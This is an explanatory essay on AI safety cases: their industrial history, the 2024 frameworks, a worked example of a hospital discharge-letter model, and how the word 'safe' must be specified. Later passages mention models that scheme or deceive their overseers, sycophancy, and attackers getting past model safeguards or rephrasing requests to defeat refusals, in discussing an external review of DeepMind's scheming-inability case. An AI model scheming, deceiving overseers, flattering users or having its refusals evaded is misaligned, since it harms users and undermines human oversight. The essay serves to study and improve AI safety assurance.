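# What a safety case for an AI system must claim, and how its key terms are specified

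## Safety cases and the step from testing a model to deploying it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, usually before a decision such as whether to start up a plant or put an aircraft into service, and a regulator or other reviewer checks it for flaws. Engineers in the nuclear, oil, rail and defence industries have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been adapting the method to the decision of whether to deploy an AI model that has passed its tests.

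The top-level claim of a safety case is that the system is acceptably safe. The supporting evidence can be test results, engineering analyses or records of past operation. An argument explains why this evidence gives reason to believe the claim. The context specifies which version of the system the claim covers, what job it does and under which conditions.

The argument is the part that authors tend to neglect. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes safety cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that trace how failures combine into an accident) but almost no explanation of how these related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the reasoning. Good test results therefore are not a safety case without an argument connecting them to those objectives. This matters for AI, where test results are plentiful.

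### Where the method comes from

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Other industries mostly followed after disasters of their own. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and the accident at Seveso in Italy came two years later. By 1984 British regulations required manufacturers who handled dangerous substances to write a safety report on what could go wrong at their sites. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men, Lord Cullen's public inquiry endorsed safety cases for the offshore industry. Railways adopted them after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail accident. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reports that the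 Ministry of Defence wrote them into its procurement standard in 1996, and that they are also used in civil aviation and, more recently, in car manufacturing.

The accidents pushed regulators away from detailed rules and towards goals. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson 2002), a history by an offshore safety official, gives an example of each. A British regulation of 1965 forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the owner to decide which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. Safety cases take the second approach. The regulator sets a goal, the operator argues that the installation meets it, and once the regulator has accepted the case, running the installation in a way that departs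 from it is an offence.

An operator who has to argue that a whole installation is safe needs a view on what "safe" means, and so does the official who must accept or refuse the argument. An inspector with a checklist for power presses can complete it without one.

Safety cases have a mixed record. Wilkinson describes an operator who, while preparing one, noticed long runs of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this before any regulator had asked. But the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted how easily preparing a safety case turns into paperwork. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries have adopted them because they look sensible rather than on conclusive evidence that they work.

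### Safe for what, and where

AI researchers often borrow their definition of a safety case from British military procurement. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a contractor's safety case has to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The Ministry defines the operating environment as every external condition, natural or induced, to which the system is exposed. It warns contractors that a normal function that causes no hazard in one environment can lead to hazardous behaviour in a new one.

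According to Kelly, "Context-free safety is impossible to argue." He gives the example of a house brick, which is harmless in a garden wall, but the same brick could kill someone if it sat on the edge of a scaffold above a pavement. So one can write a safety case only for a brick in a particular use. If that use changes, someone has to review the argument, even if every test result in it is still true.

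### The move to AI

Two papers from 2024 carried the idea over to advanced AI. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, were concerned with catastrophes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and laid out a procedure in six steps:

1. Define what the developer proposes to deploy and where. This "macrosystem" takes in the models, the software around them and the people who supervise them.
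2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes, so that "won't cause a catastrophe" becomes a list of concrete events, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's server.
3. Justify the assumptions about the deployment setting, for instance that firms with permission to retrain the model will keep to the terms of service.
4. Break the macrosystem into smaller subsystems, such as one model together with the filter that monitors its outputs.
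5. Show that each subsystem, acting alone, has an acceptably low probability of bringing about one of the listed outcomes.
6. Do the same for the ways in which subsystems could bring one about together.

For the fifth step, they distinguished four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting (inability), that safeguards around it prevent the harm (control), that it could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe (deference). They expected developers to move from the earlier arguments to the later ones as models grow more capable.

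*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a finished safety case into four components. The *scope* states the conditions under which the case holds: the system, how people access it, which later changes the case covers, and which uses it excludes. The *objectives* define "safe enough", typically as a risk threshold that the system must not exceed. The *arguments* break the objectives into smaller claims, and the *evidence* supports those claims.

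Their sketch of such a case concerns a general-purpose model open to anyone with a free online account. Its scope allows for one year of improvements in prompting and in the software wrapped around the model, after which the developer must write a new case. A case's scope can also exclude whole uses, such as medical diagnosis in their example, but the developer may then have to explain what will stop people from using the model that way.

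Buhl and colleagues insisted that a safety case's objective must concern outcomes. A safety case cannot stop at a claim about process, such as "We tested the system with the best available techniques." It starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and its argument has to overcome that presumption.

The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, two international surveys of the field, use both papers to define safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their policies for managing severe risks. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body reviews the safety case for a model with certain dangerous capabilities, and general release requires that body's approval (Google DeepMind, 2025). Later in 2025, the company extended these reviews to large internal rollouts,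 according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research programme in 2024. It published outlines, which it calls sketches, because it judged that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the day.

Safety engineers have criticized AI developers' safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that developers argue for safety too late and from too little evidence, calling a system safe because they tested it just before release and found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engineers appeal to design decisions made over years, with testing as one step among many, rather than to the fact that the aircraft they tested did not crash. Habli and colleagues object that the AI work judges a model's capabilities apart from any specific deployment.

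That second complaint is only partly fair to the 2024 papers, since both require the developer to describe the setting. It does fit the inability argument, which Buhl and colleagues expected early cases to rely on. If a model could not help to build a weapon under any realistic conditions, the details of its deployment hardly matter. Most practical questions about AI cannot be settled this way. A model that writes about medicines can write down the wrong dose, and whether it does so, and whether anyone is harmed, depends on the setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that a modern model's behaviour varies with the prompt and its risks shift when someone retrains it or connects it to new tools, a difficulty that aviation and nuclear engineers meet less often.

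### From test result to "safe"

Take away the diagrams and the appendices, and a case that rests on testing comes down to three lines:

1. The model showed property S under evaluation.
2. Deployment resembles the evaluation in the ways that matter.
3. So the model is safe in deployment.

An evaluation here is a test of a model, or of a system built on it, under conditions the tester has chosen. Deployment is the system in use, with its real users, tasks and safeguards.

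Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft its discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened during the stay and which medicines to continue, at what dose. A clinician reads each letter before it goes out. In a test of 30,000 of these reviewed letters, all for adult patients, the hospital finds no serious dosing error. It then asks whether the system is safe to deploy.

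In this example, property S is the absence of serious dosing errors in reviewed letters for adults, and it depends on both the model and the clinician. The test does not measure how many of the model's wrong doses the clinician caught, so the result applies only where clinicians review letters as carefully as they did during the test. It also does not apply to the children's ward, where doses often depend on body weight and nobody has tested the model.

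Clymer and colleagues name two ways a test can fail to represent use. One is distribution shift, where the conditions of use differ from those of the test, as they would if clinicians began to skim the letters after six months of clean drafts. The other is the rare input that causes a serious failure, too uncommon to turn up in the test but common enough to turn up in use. If serious errors occurred independently in one letter out of 10,000, a test of 30,000 letters would still contain none about 5% of the time. At one in 100,000, it would contain none about 74% of the time. The hospital therefore has good grounds to think such errors are rare, but much weaker grounds to think none will occur.

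But grant the resemblance in full. Grant even that the hospital will never send out a reviewed letter for an adult with a serious dosing error in it. What follows from the first two lines is that property S will persist in deployment, and nothing more. The word "safe" occurs in neither of them. It arrives in the conclusion from nowhere, and to earn its place there it needs a further premise, something like: *if the reviewed letters contain no serious dosing errors, the system is safe for this use.*

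A sceptical doctor could accept every figure in the test and still reject that premise, because a letter with correct doses may leave out an allergy or give the date of another patient's follow-up appointment.

The 2024 papers allow for the missing premise. Clymer and colleagues' template for trustworthiness arguments, which is the closest to the three lines above, requires evaluators to find a behavioural property that "implies the AI systems would not achieve an unacceptable outcome". The word "implies" supplies the premise, and the unacceptable outcomes are those the developer listed in the second of the six steps. Buhl and colleagues ask for the same connection when a developer argues from its own safety policy. The developer must show that the model stays below the policy's capability limits and explain why staying below them avoids unacceptable risk.

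The hospital has done neither. It has evidence and most of a scope (adult patients, with a clinician who reads every letter), but only the word "safe" where Buhl and colleagues would look for an objective. The hospital must decide what that word should cover before it can know what other kinds of error to test for, or when to stop testing.

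## What the main claim asserts and what "safe" leaves open

The main claim of a safety case is the statement that the rest of the case must establish. So far, the hospital's main claim is only "the system is safe".

Safety engineers commonly start from William Lowrance's definition in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), under which a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, applies this to AI, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Engineers can estimate the risk but cannot measure whether people should accept it. Lowrance left that decision to the public and its representatives.

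Habli adds that whether a risk is acceptable depends on who is judging it and what else they take into account. Fischhoff (1994) similarly argued in *Acceptable Risk* that people should judge a technology's risks together with its benefits, and should consider the views of everyone who may be exposed. In the hospital, doctors save time on letters while patients bear most of the risk of a bad letter. A doctor and a patient could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the system is safe.

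If "safe" means that the risks are acceptable given the benefits, then something dangerous can count as safe. Someone with a fatal cancer may reasonably accept an experimental drug that kills one patient in ten, but hardly anyone would call that drug safe. An author who counts benefits when deciding that a risk is acceptable should therefore say so, because some readers will take "safe" to mean that harm is unlikely.

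### Filling in the blanks

Lowrance's definition leaves at least six things for the author to fill in: which harms the claim covers, who might suffer them, how likely and severe they may be, in what configuration and setting the system runs, for how long the claim holds, and what the system is better or worse than. The hospital might fill them in like this:

> For the next twelve months, when this version of the model drafts discharge letters for adult inpatients and a clinician checks each draft against the patient's record, fewer than one letter in 10,000 will give a wrong dose or omit a medicine or allergy in a way that could kill the patient or put them back in hospital. This rate is no worse than the rate in letters doctors write themselves.

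The wording is clumsy, but each part matters, and changing any one of them can turn a true claim into a false one.

The hospital tested for only one harm, wrong doses, but omissions may well be the bigger problem. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from 10 physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. Where the physicians found inaccuracies, they complained more often of missing or confusing information than of invented information. Invented information could still be dangerous. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", which could have led a doctor to the wrong treatment.

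A Dutch hospital has tested a real discharge-letter system. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, took 292 cases from one week in April 2025 and paired each physician's summary with one that GPT-4o had written from the patient's notes. Two clinicians, who did not know which was which, rated each summary from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness, and answered whether they would trust it in routine use. They reported no invented information at all. But 20 of the model's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Nine of these lacked a management plan and five lacked details of medication. If the hospital had defined harm as invented facts, the system would have looked flawless. (Even that result is weaker than it sounds, because the raters could not see the full records, and a plausible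 invention is hard to spot without them.)

Listing "omissions" as a harm does not fully specify "safe" either. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, defines an omission as missing information that was "necessary for safe and effective patient care". That is a sensible working definition for a clinician, but it is circular here because it uses "safe" to define a harm that was meant to explain "safe". The hospital still needs to list the necessary information, such as medicines, allergies and follow-up appointments.

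An average can also hide a higher risk to some patients. Suppose that 2% of patients have failing kidneys and need reduced doses, and that every serious error falls on them. An overall rate of one in 10,000 would then be one in 200 for that group, so the claim would be true of adult inpatients as a whole but false for those with kidney disease. In the Dutch study, the median correctness score for the model's summaries was 5 in both orthopaedics and neurology, but scores ranged from 4.5 to 5 in orthopaedics and from 2 to 5 in neurology.

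The published figures for "how likely" are hard to compare. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a method for flagging errors in medical summaries, cites rates ranging from 1–2% in controlled note-writing to 42% of summaries with at least one invented statement. The higher figure comes from *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), which checked what GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote about 100 adult visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Those models are old, and current ones probably do better. The rate also depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per letter. If 1.5% of sentences contain an error, and errors occur independently, the rate per sentence is below 2%, but a letter of 20 sentences has a 26% chance of containing at least one error.

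The expected number of errors also depends on how many letters the hospital sends. If it sends 40,000 a year and one in 10,000 has a serious error, it should expect about four such errors, and the chance of getting through the year without any is about 2%. The hospital could therefore truthfully claim a very low error rate while knowing that it will almost certainly harm or endanger somebody. The claim also needs to specify how severe an error must be to count. A tenfold overdose of a blood thinner and the wrong strength of vitamin D are both dosing errors, and a claim that holds for the first kind could fail if the hospital counted the second.

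Mehri and colleagues are unusually clear about which configuration they tested. They rated the model's unedited text, although doctors must review and edit every draft in the tool's present clinical use. This was a reasonable way to find out how good the model was on its own, but their figures do not measure how many defective letters would get past a doctor. The imaginary hospital tested letters after review and knows little about the drafts, so neither result can substitute for the other. The setting can also change while the software stays the same. Habli includes in the relevant context the temptation to rely on technology to make up for staff shortages. If managers notice that letters now take two minutes and halve the time they allow for them, clinicians will still be "checking each draft", but less well.

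The claim also covers "this version of the model" for twelve months, but the hospital may not be able to promise that the version will stay the same for that long. In the Dutch hospital, the electronic records supplier chose and maintained the model, and the researchers could not replace it or adjust its settings. If the supplier installs an update in month four, the claim no longer covers the letters sent after that, even if the new model is better.

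The word "safe" also leaves the comparison open. In the Dutch results, both kinds of summary had a median total score of 14 out of 15. But the doctors' summaries were more complete and the model's more concise, and in the total, a point for brevity can cancel a point lost for leaving something out. That may be fair for judging prose, but brevity does not make up for omitting an allergy. Both raters trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's. They both rejected nine of the model's and none of the doctors'. So the claim that the model's summaries are "as good as the doctors' letters" is true for total score but not for completeness or trust. The comparison could also be with something worse than a doctor's finished letter. Of the 1,065 patients discharged that week, only 300 had one that the researchers could use. If many of the others were still waiting, the realistic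 alternative to an AI letter may sometimes be a late letter, which is also dangerous.

### The forms a main claim can take

Few authors will write out a sentence as long as the hospital's. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims made in AI safety cases into types that deliberately overlap, so one claim can belong to several. The types differ in which details they specify and which they leave open.

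An *absolute* claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a purpose. Lee and colleagues' example is "AI System X is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments." In principle this kind of claim commits its author to the most, since any unacceptable harm from summarising documents would refute it, but in practice it commits the author to very little until someone specifies which harms are unacceptable. Lee and colleagues treat the absolute claim as a placeholder for more specific claims beneath it. This works if those claims exist and together establish the absolute claim, which is still a poor summary for anyone who reads nothing else.

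A *comparative* claim, also called marginal, is that the system is at least as safe as something else, such as the previous version or the people who did the job before. It suits cases where nobody can measure the absolute risk. The author must defend both the fairness of the comparison and the choice of comparator, because a system that is no worse than a dangerous one can still be dangerous. Lee and colleagues found that authors often invoke a baseline without saying whether anyone had established that it was safe, or how much worse a system could be and still count as "no worse".

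That last omission matters when versions follow each other quickly. If each version may be up to 5% riskier than the one before and still pass, then after ten versions the risk could be 63% higher than at the start, even though every version passed. A developer can avoid this by always comparing with the same fixed baseline, but must then keep an old system available for testing.

Lee and colleagues' own case study has several of these difficulties. It describes a pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two officials who score bids for government contracts. No bid has a "correct" score, so they compared how often reviewers disagreed across 200 synthetic bids. Two humans disagreed 3.0% of the time, and a human and the AI disagreed 2.8% of the time. They conclude that the new process is no worse than the old one and slightly better.

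The pilot may be fine, but a comparison of disagreement rates can't support a claim as broad as "at least as safe, fair, and reliable". If the percentages count bids, the difference is less than one bid in 200. Agreement also doesn't show that a score is correct, since two reviewers can agree on an unfair score, and an AI that tended to repeat the obvious judgement would often agree with people. The 5% tolerance is also confusing. Lee and colleagues introduce it as a limit on how much worse the new process may be, but then compare it with the 2.8% itself. On that second reading, the new process could have passed even if disagreement had risen from 3.0% to 4.9%, which is hard to reconcile with "no worse than".

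A *constrained* claim is that the system is safe under stated conditions, for example when authorised employees use it with text from internal sources. Most claims in the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed were conditional in some way, and so is the hospital's. Such a claim commits its author to the conditions as well as the result, and somebody has to make sure that the conditions hold. If the hospital restricts its claim to adults but nothing stops the children's ward from opening the tool, the claim is still true but does nothing to protect the children.

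Constraints can also be abused, because an author can keep narrowing a claim until it is true but useless. "Safe when a clinician catches every error" is an extreme example. One remedy is to claim that the system operates within validated limits, detects when it has left them, and then stops or hands over to a human. Lee and colleagues call this an envelope-constrained claim. It is only as reliable as the system's ability to detect that it has left those limits. A hospital's software could easily check a patient's age and refuse to draft letters for anyone under 18, but it could not easily detect that a tired clinician has stopped reading the drafts.

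*Capability-limited* claims rest on what the system cannot do. Some limits are external, such as having no internet connection or being able to use only approved tools. Others lie in the model itself, such as lacking certain knowledge or refusing certain requests. Lee and colleagues count both kinds as "cannot", but refusals are harder to establish than a missing network connection, which an engineer can check directly. Even if a model refused every harmful request in testing, the safety case needs further evidence that no rephrasing would get it to comply.

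Even a secure limit may do little to prevent the harm in question. The hospital could truthfully claim that its system cannot prescribe, order or dispense any drug. That stops the system from causing an overdose directly, but it is more likely that a family doctor would read the wrong dose in the letter and prescribe it.

A *threshold-based* claim is that a system stays on the right side of a stated number. Lee and colleagues list this as a type of claim, although they develop it mainly as a way of arguing. Readers can see what would refute such a claim. Its author is committed to the number, the method of measuring it, and some reason why that number marks the limit of acceptable risk. That reason tends to be missing. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25, but the example doesn't explain what a score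 of 0.25 means for anyone who might be hurt. Developers and regulators also use proxies that are even less closely connected to harm, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. Where several thresholds conflict, Lee and colleagues ask authors to declare beforehand how they will combine them, which at least prevents authors from choosing the rule after seeing the results.

It is unclear how to set a numerical risk threshold for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues point out that if risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, and the severity of human extinction is effectively infinite, then even a negligible probability of extinction is an unacceptable risk. They turn to a principle from British safety regulation that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows an operator to stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate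 to the improvement. The operator must then make a judgment instead of applying a fixed threshold, because what is practicable depends on the available alternatives and their cost.

### Tests run and standards met

All of these forms are claims about outcomes, not about which tests the developer ran or which standard it followed. If a patient dies because a letter gave the wrong dose, the statement "we tested 30,000 letters and met the hospital's software standard" is still true. A claim about outcomes can turn out false because of what happens to patients, so its author has a reason to look for ways they could come to harm.

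The detailed rules that regulators moved away from did not provide that incentive. In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) describe how these rules led to a culture of "box ticking", in which companies paid more attention to compliance than to the risks of what they were building. The rules also lagged behind the technology and delayed improvements that did not fit them.

Lee and colleagues allow arguments from compliance, in which a developer shows that the system follows a safety framework and claims that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The logic is valid, but the argument's strength depends almost entirely on the second claim. That claim may be credible when decades of accident records support a standard. Frontier AI has no comparable record, and Feakins and colleagues note that it does not yet have the settled industry standards from which engineers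 in other fields derive their safety requirements.

In another example, a document-evaluation system passes four layers of checks. The organisation has documented its risk classification, the system has passed fairness and robustness tests "with > 95% success", only approved users can change the model, and staff log incidents within a day. The example's conclusion is that a system that has passed all four layers is acceptable and safe. But a very dangerous system with good paperwork could pass three of the four. And if a 95% pass rate meant that one letter in 20 was defective, the hospital would send out 2,000 defective letters a year.

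A team's process still counts as evidence supporting the main claim. A team that tested carefully is more likely to have found the dangerous faults, and an auditor can check how carefully it tested.

### Wider harms and narrower cases

The blank for harms has become harder to fill because people who work on AI no longer agree on what counts as harm. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 to describe how words to do with harm gradually widen in meaning. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child. It came to include shunning a colleague at work (horizontal creep, to new kinds of thing) and one-off or unintended slights (vertical creep, to milder things).

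They start from safety engineering, where a system is unsafe if it poses an unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment, and "health" covers death, injury and severe psychological damage. They then give examples of AI researchers and governments using "safety" more broadly. The term has expanded horizontally to other kinds of harm, including discrimination, damage to democracy, and human extinction or loss of control over advanced AI. It has also expanded vertically to milder harms, such as low mood, anxiety and emotional dependence on chatbots. They attribute this partly to the technology, since a language model, unlike a power station, can flatter a lonely person or flood an election with fake news.

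The evidence is a selection of quotations, not a count of how usage changed over the years, and the account of a single word gradually broadening in meaning is perhaps too simple. It isn't clear that researchers who worry about extinction started from the engineers' definition and broadened it. The two communities may have used the same word for different things. Fearnley and Habli partly concede this in a footnote, where they explain that they are also tracking a shift from safety in general to AI safety in particular. How the disagreement arose matters little to someone writing a safety case, because readers from all of these traditions will read the same main claim.

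A discharge letter might give every dose correctly and omit no allergy, but describe a patient in severe pain as "drug-seeking". Under the engineering baseline, the phrase is a safety problem only if it leads to physical harm or serious distress, for instance because the next doctor refuses painkillers. Under the wider usage, the phrase is itself a safety problem, and a worse one if the model uses it more often for some ethnic groups than for others. The hospital's claim about doses, medicines and allergies could therefore be true, and readers who use "safe" in the wider sense could still believe that the system was unsafe.

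Some critics object to this broader meaning of safety. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher whom Fearnley and Habli quote, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared it to asking the American workplace safety agency to retrain people who had lost their jobs. Fearnley and Habli don't take sides, but they see a benefit for safety cases, because a broader word obliges authors to specify which harms they mean and how they made trade-offs between them. It does give authors a reason to be specific, but it also makes it easier for less careful authors to be vague, and the paper offers no evidence on which happens more often.

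The word "safe" also leaves open whether a case covers accidents, deliberate misuse or both. Habli follows the usual engineering practice of treating unintended harm as a matter of safety and malicious harm as a matter of security. Many safety cases for advanced AI do not make this distinction and deal largely with people who would misuse a model to build weapons. An engineer who reads "safe" in such a case could assume that it covers accidents, which it may hardly mention.

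Although the meaning of "safe" has widened, many of the safety cases that researchers write for advanced AI cover only catastrophes, and mostly at the moment of release. Feakins and colleagues think that developers start arguing for safety too late, and they also object to considering only catastrophic harms. They give the example of a misspecified goal, where training has taught a model to pursue something slightly different from what its designers wanted. They ask whether this becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides that. The same fault might show up much earlier as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which can reinforce prejudice or harm someone who is mentally unwell. A case limited to catastrophe leaves out these harms, even though they may be the first sign of a fault that could later do worse.

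A safety case that covers only release omits decisions made before and after it. Before release, a developer chooses whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but whose reasoning people cannot follow. After release, somebody has to watch for new problems until the system is retired. In the Dutch hospital, some choices about the discharge-letter tool were already settled by release. The tool received laboratory results and vital signs only where a doctor had mentioned them in the notes, and the supplier kept the exact instructions to the model secret. Those choices affect what a letter is likely to leave out, and a hospital that starts its safety case at release has to accept them.

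Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they reduce its likelihood or severity, and then a named person or body, the "risk owner", decides whether to accept the residual risk. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1% in their tests. Someone still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. If the main claim is only that the model is safe, a reader cannot tell whether anyone accepted that risk, or who did.

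Narrow safety cases are still useful, because an argument about one kind of disaster is easier to check than an argument about every harm a model could do. Clymer and colleagues openly restricted theirs to catastrophes. Feakins and colleagues do nearly the same in their worked example. Its top-level goal is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and it covers two hazards: models that deceive their overseers, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The example spreads safeguards over development, deployment and the period afterwards, so it addresses their complaint about release better than their complaint about catastrophe. Its goal does name catastrophe, though, and "the system is safe" would have hidden that limit.

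### Description or verdict

Kaas and Habli argue that if the hospital fills in every blank, the claim that an AI system is acceptably safe simply states a fact. They discuss a system that predicts when a patient in intensive care can manage without a breathing tube. Whether the hospital *ought* to use it is a separate question.

They anticipate the objection that "safe" sounds like advice, as when somebody says lifts are safe to ride in. They reply that whether a lift's cables are a hundred times stronger than they need to be is a matter of fact, but whether they should be a thousand times stronger is a matter of values. By the time anyone calls the lift safe, they write, "the normative work has already been done", because someone has set the threshold and the remaining task is to check whether the lift meets it.

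When a claim is fully specified, the question of whether it is true can mostly be separated from the question of whether the risk is acceptable. A doctor who thinks that one serious error in 10,000 letters is far too many can still look at the same test as the hospital's director and agree that the rate is below one in 10,000. Without some such separation, they could not work out what they disagreed about.

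There is a philosophical reason to doubt that values can be separated from measurement in the case of "safe". Philosophers call concepts like "cruel" and "kind" thick because they describe and evaluate at once. *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), a doctoral thesis from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that the description and the judgement make sense only as a whole, and rejects the traditional view that a thick concept can be split into the two. It counts risk and safety among these concepts. If that is right, nobody can fix the values once in a threshold and leave the rest to measurement.

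The hospital's claim partly supports this. It covers errors that "could kill the patient or put them back in hospital", but a reviewer will meet letters where that is unclear, such as one that gives a slightly high dose of a sedative for a frail woman of 85. To decide whether that error counts, the reviewer must decide how much danger to her matters, and the threshold doesn't specify this. The amount of evidence raises the same difficulty. The hospital's clean test supports a rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but only a rate below about one in 6,500 with 99% confidence. Whether the test meets the threshold therefore depends on how sure the hospital wants to be, and how sure it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Kaas and Habli accept in a footnote that two people may read the same evidence as sufficient and insufficient, and that the two dimensions are hard to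 separate in practice. They maintain only that one can separate them conceptually.

Safety is still not a matter of taste. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, also concludes that risk and safety are thick concepts, but adds that their evaluative side does not threaten the objective side of risk. People's values affect which wrong doses in a batch of letters they consider serious, but not how many wrong doses there are.

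The problem with Kaas and Habli's view is more with the word "safe" than with the threshold. A doctor who finds a threshold of one in 10,000 too lax can still say that a system meets the hospital's threshold. She would not say that it is safe, because that would commit her to a standard she rejects. An author who writes "safe" in a main claim therefore reports that the system met the threshold and also endorses that threshold, whoever set it, and the endorsement needs its own argument.

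## Whether the meaning of "safe" must be stated for the context

None of this yet obliges the hospital to write its definition down. The team that ran the test could know exactly which errors they had in mind, how many they would tolerate and on which wards, and still put only "the system is safe for writing discharge letters" at the top of their safety case. They would all understand it. The argument that this is not good enough goes like this:

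1. Whether a system is safe depends on how one fills in the blanks that the word leaves open, such as which harms count and how likely they may be.
2. A reader who does not know how the author filled them in cannot tell what evidence would count against the claim.
3. Nobody can test a claim without knowing what would count against it, and a safety case that nobody can test cannot justify deployment.
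4. So a safety case must state how its author filled in the blanks.

Few people dispute that safety depends on context. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), researchers at the US National Science Foundation workshop defined safety differently but agreed that it depends on context. They also noted that its meaning varies with the kind of system. It could mean type safety in a programming language (the language rules out certain mix-ups between kinds of data), the absence of invented facts in generative AI, or collision avoidance in an autonomous aircraft. A drone could be safe in any one of these senses without being safe in the other two.

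In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) say that whether a model is acceptable depends on what people use it for. They compare tests in which attackers get past a model's safeguards in tens of percent of attempts with safety engineering targets, which can be one failure in a million hours of operation or fewer. They do not conclude from this gap alone that the models are unacceptable.

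The claim about evidence is harder to establish, and its best support comes from an external review of a safety case that left a key term undefined. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. The company did not define "severe harm" in the argument. Elsewhere it had described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and had left society to decide which incidents qualify. The reviewers thought an external review was impossible without a full definition, so they defined severe harm as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

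The definition of severe harm determined which incidents counted as evidence against DeepMind's argument. The argument assumes that a model under normal oversight would need the stealth of a top human to do severe harm. The reviewers offered two counterexamples that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. By the reviewers' definition, the CrowdStrike failure was severe harm but the Knight Capital loss was too small. DeepMind could reasonably reply that neither incident significantly harmed humanity. The assumption therefore has two counterexamples, one or none, depending on the threshold for severe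 harm, which the safety case never gave.

The setting was just as unclear. DeepMind's case covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Without knowing which, the reviewers could not judge how much harm a fault might do.

Still, they finished their review. A reader can test a vague claim by supplying a definition, but the author doesn't have to accept the result, because the author can always reply that "severe" meant something worse. An author who leaves the claim's terms undefined therefore risks nothing by making it, and a decision-maker should give it little weight.

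People can often correctly infer what a speaker leaves unstated from the conversation. Kaas and Habli imagine one developer telling another that the breathing-tube system is safe to deploy because its accuracy score was 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That may be enough between colleagues on the same project, but a clinician would need to hear what the score measures and how it relates to patients. The argument therefore strictly shows only that readers must be able to find out what "safe" means, and a reference to a published standard could be enough for that. But a safety case has readers who never met the people who wrote it, and some will open it years later because something has gone wrong. Writing the definition in the document is the only method that works for all of them.

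### Rods, bears and an invented word

In 2023 the risk researcher David Manheim made a stronger version of the argument in a post titled "Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe". Engineers check a system against requirements, he pointed out, so it must be possible for the system to fail. A manufacturer can rate a metal rod for a certain load, over a certain time, within a range of temperatures. The rod fails if it bends too far, and the same rod may pass for one range of temperatures and fail for another. Testers looked for known faults in language models, but nobody had specified what a model must never do or where people must not use it. Without such a standard, Manheim wrote, checking a model's safety is "meaningless", and a model released to the public without one "is an unsafe model".

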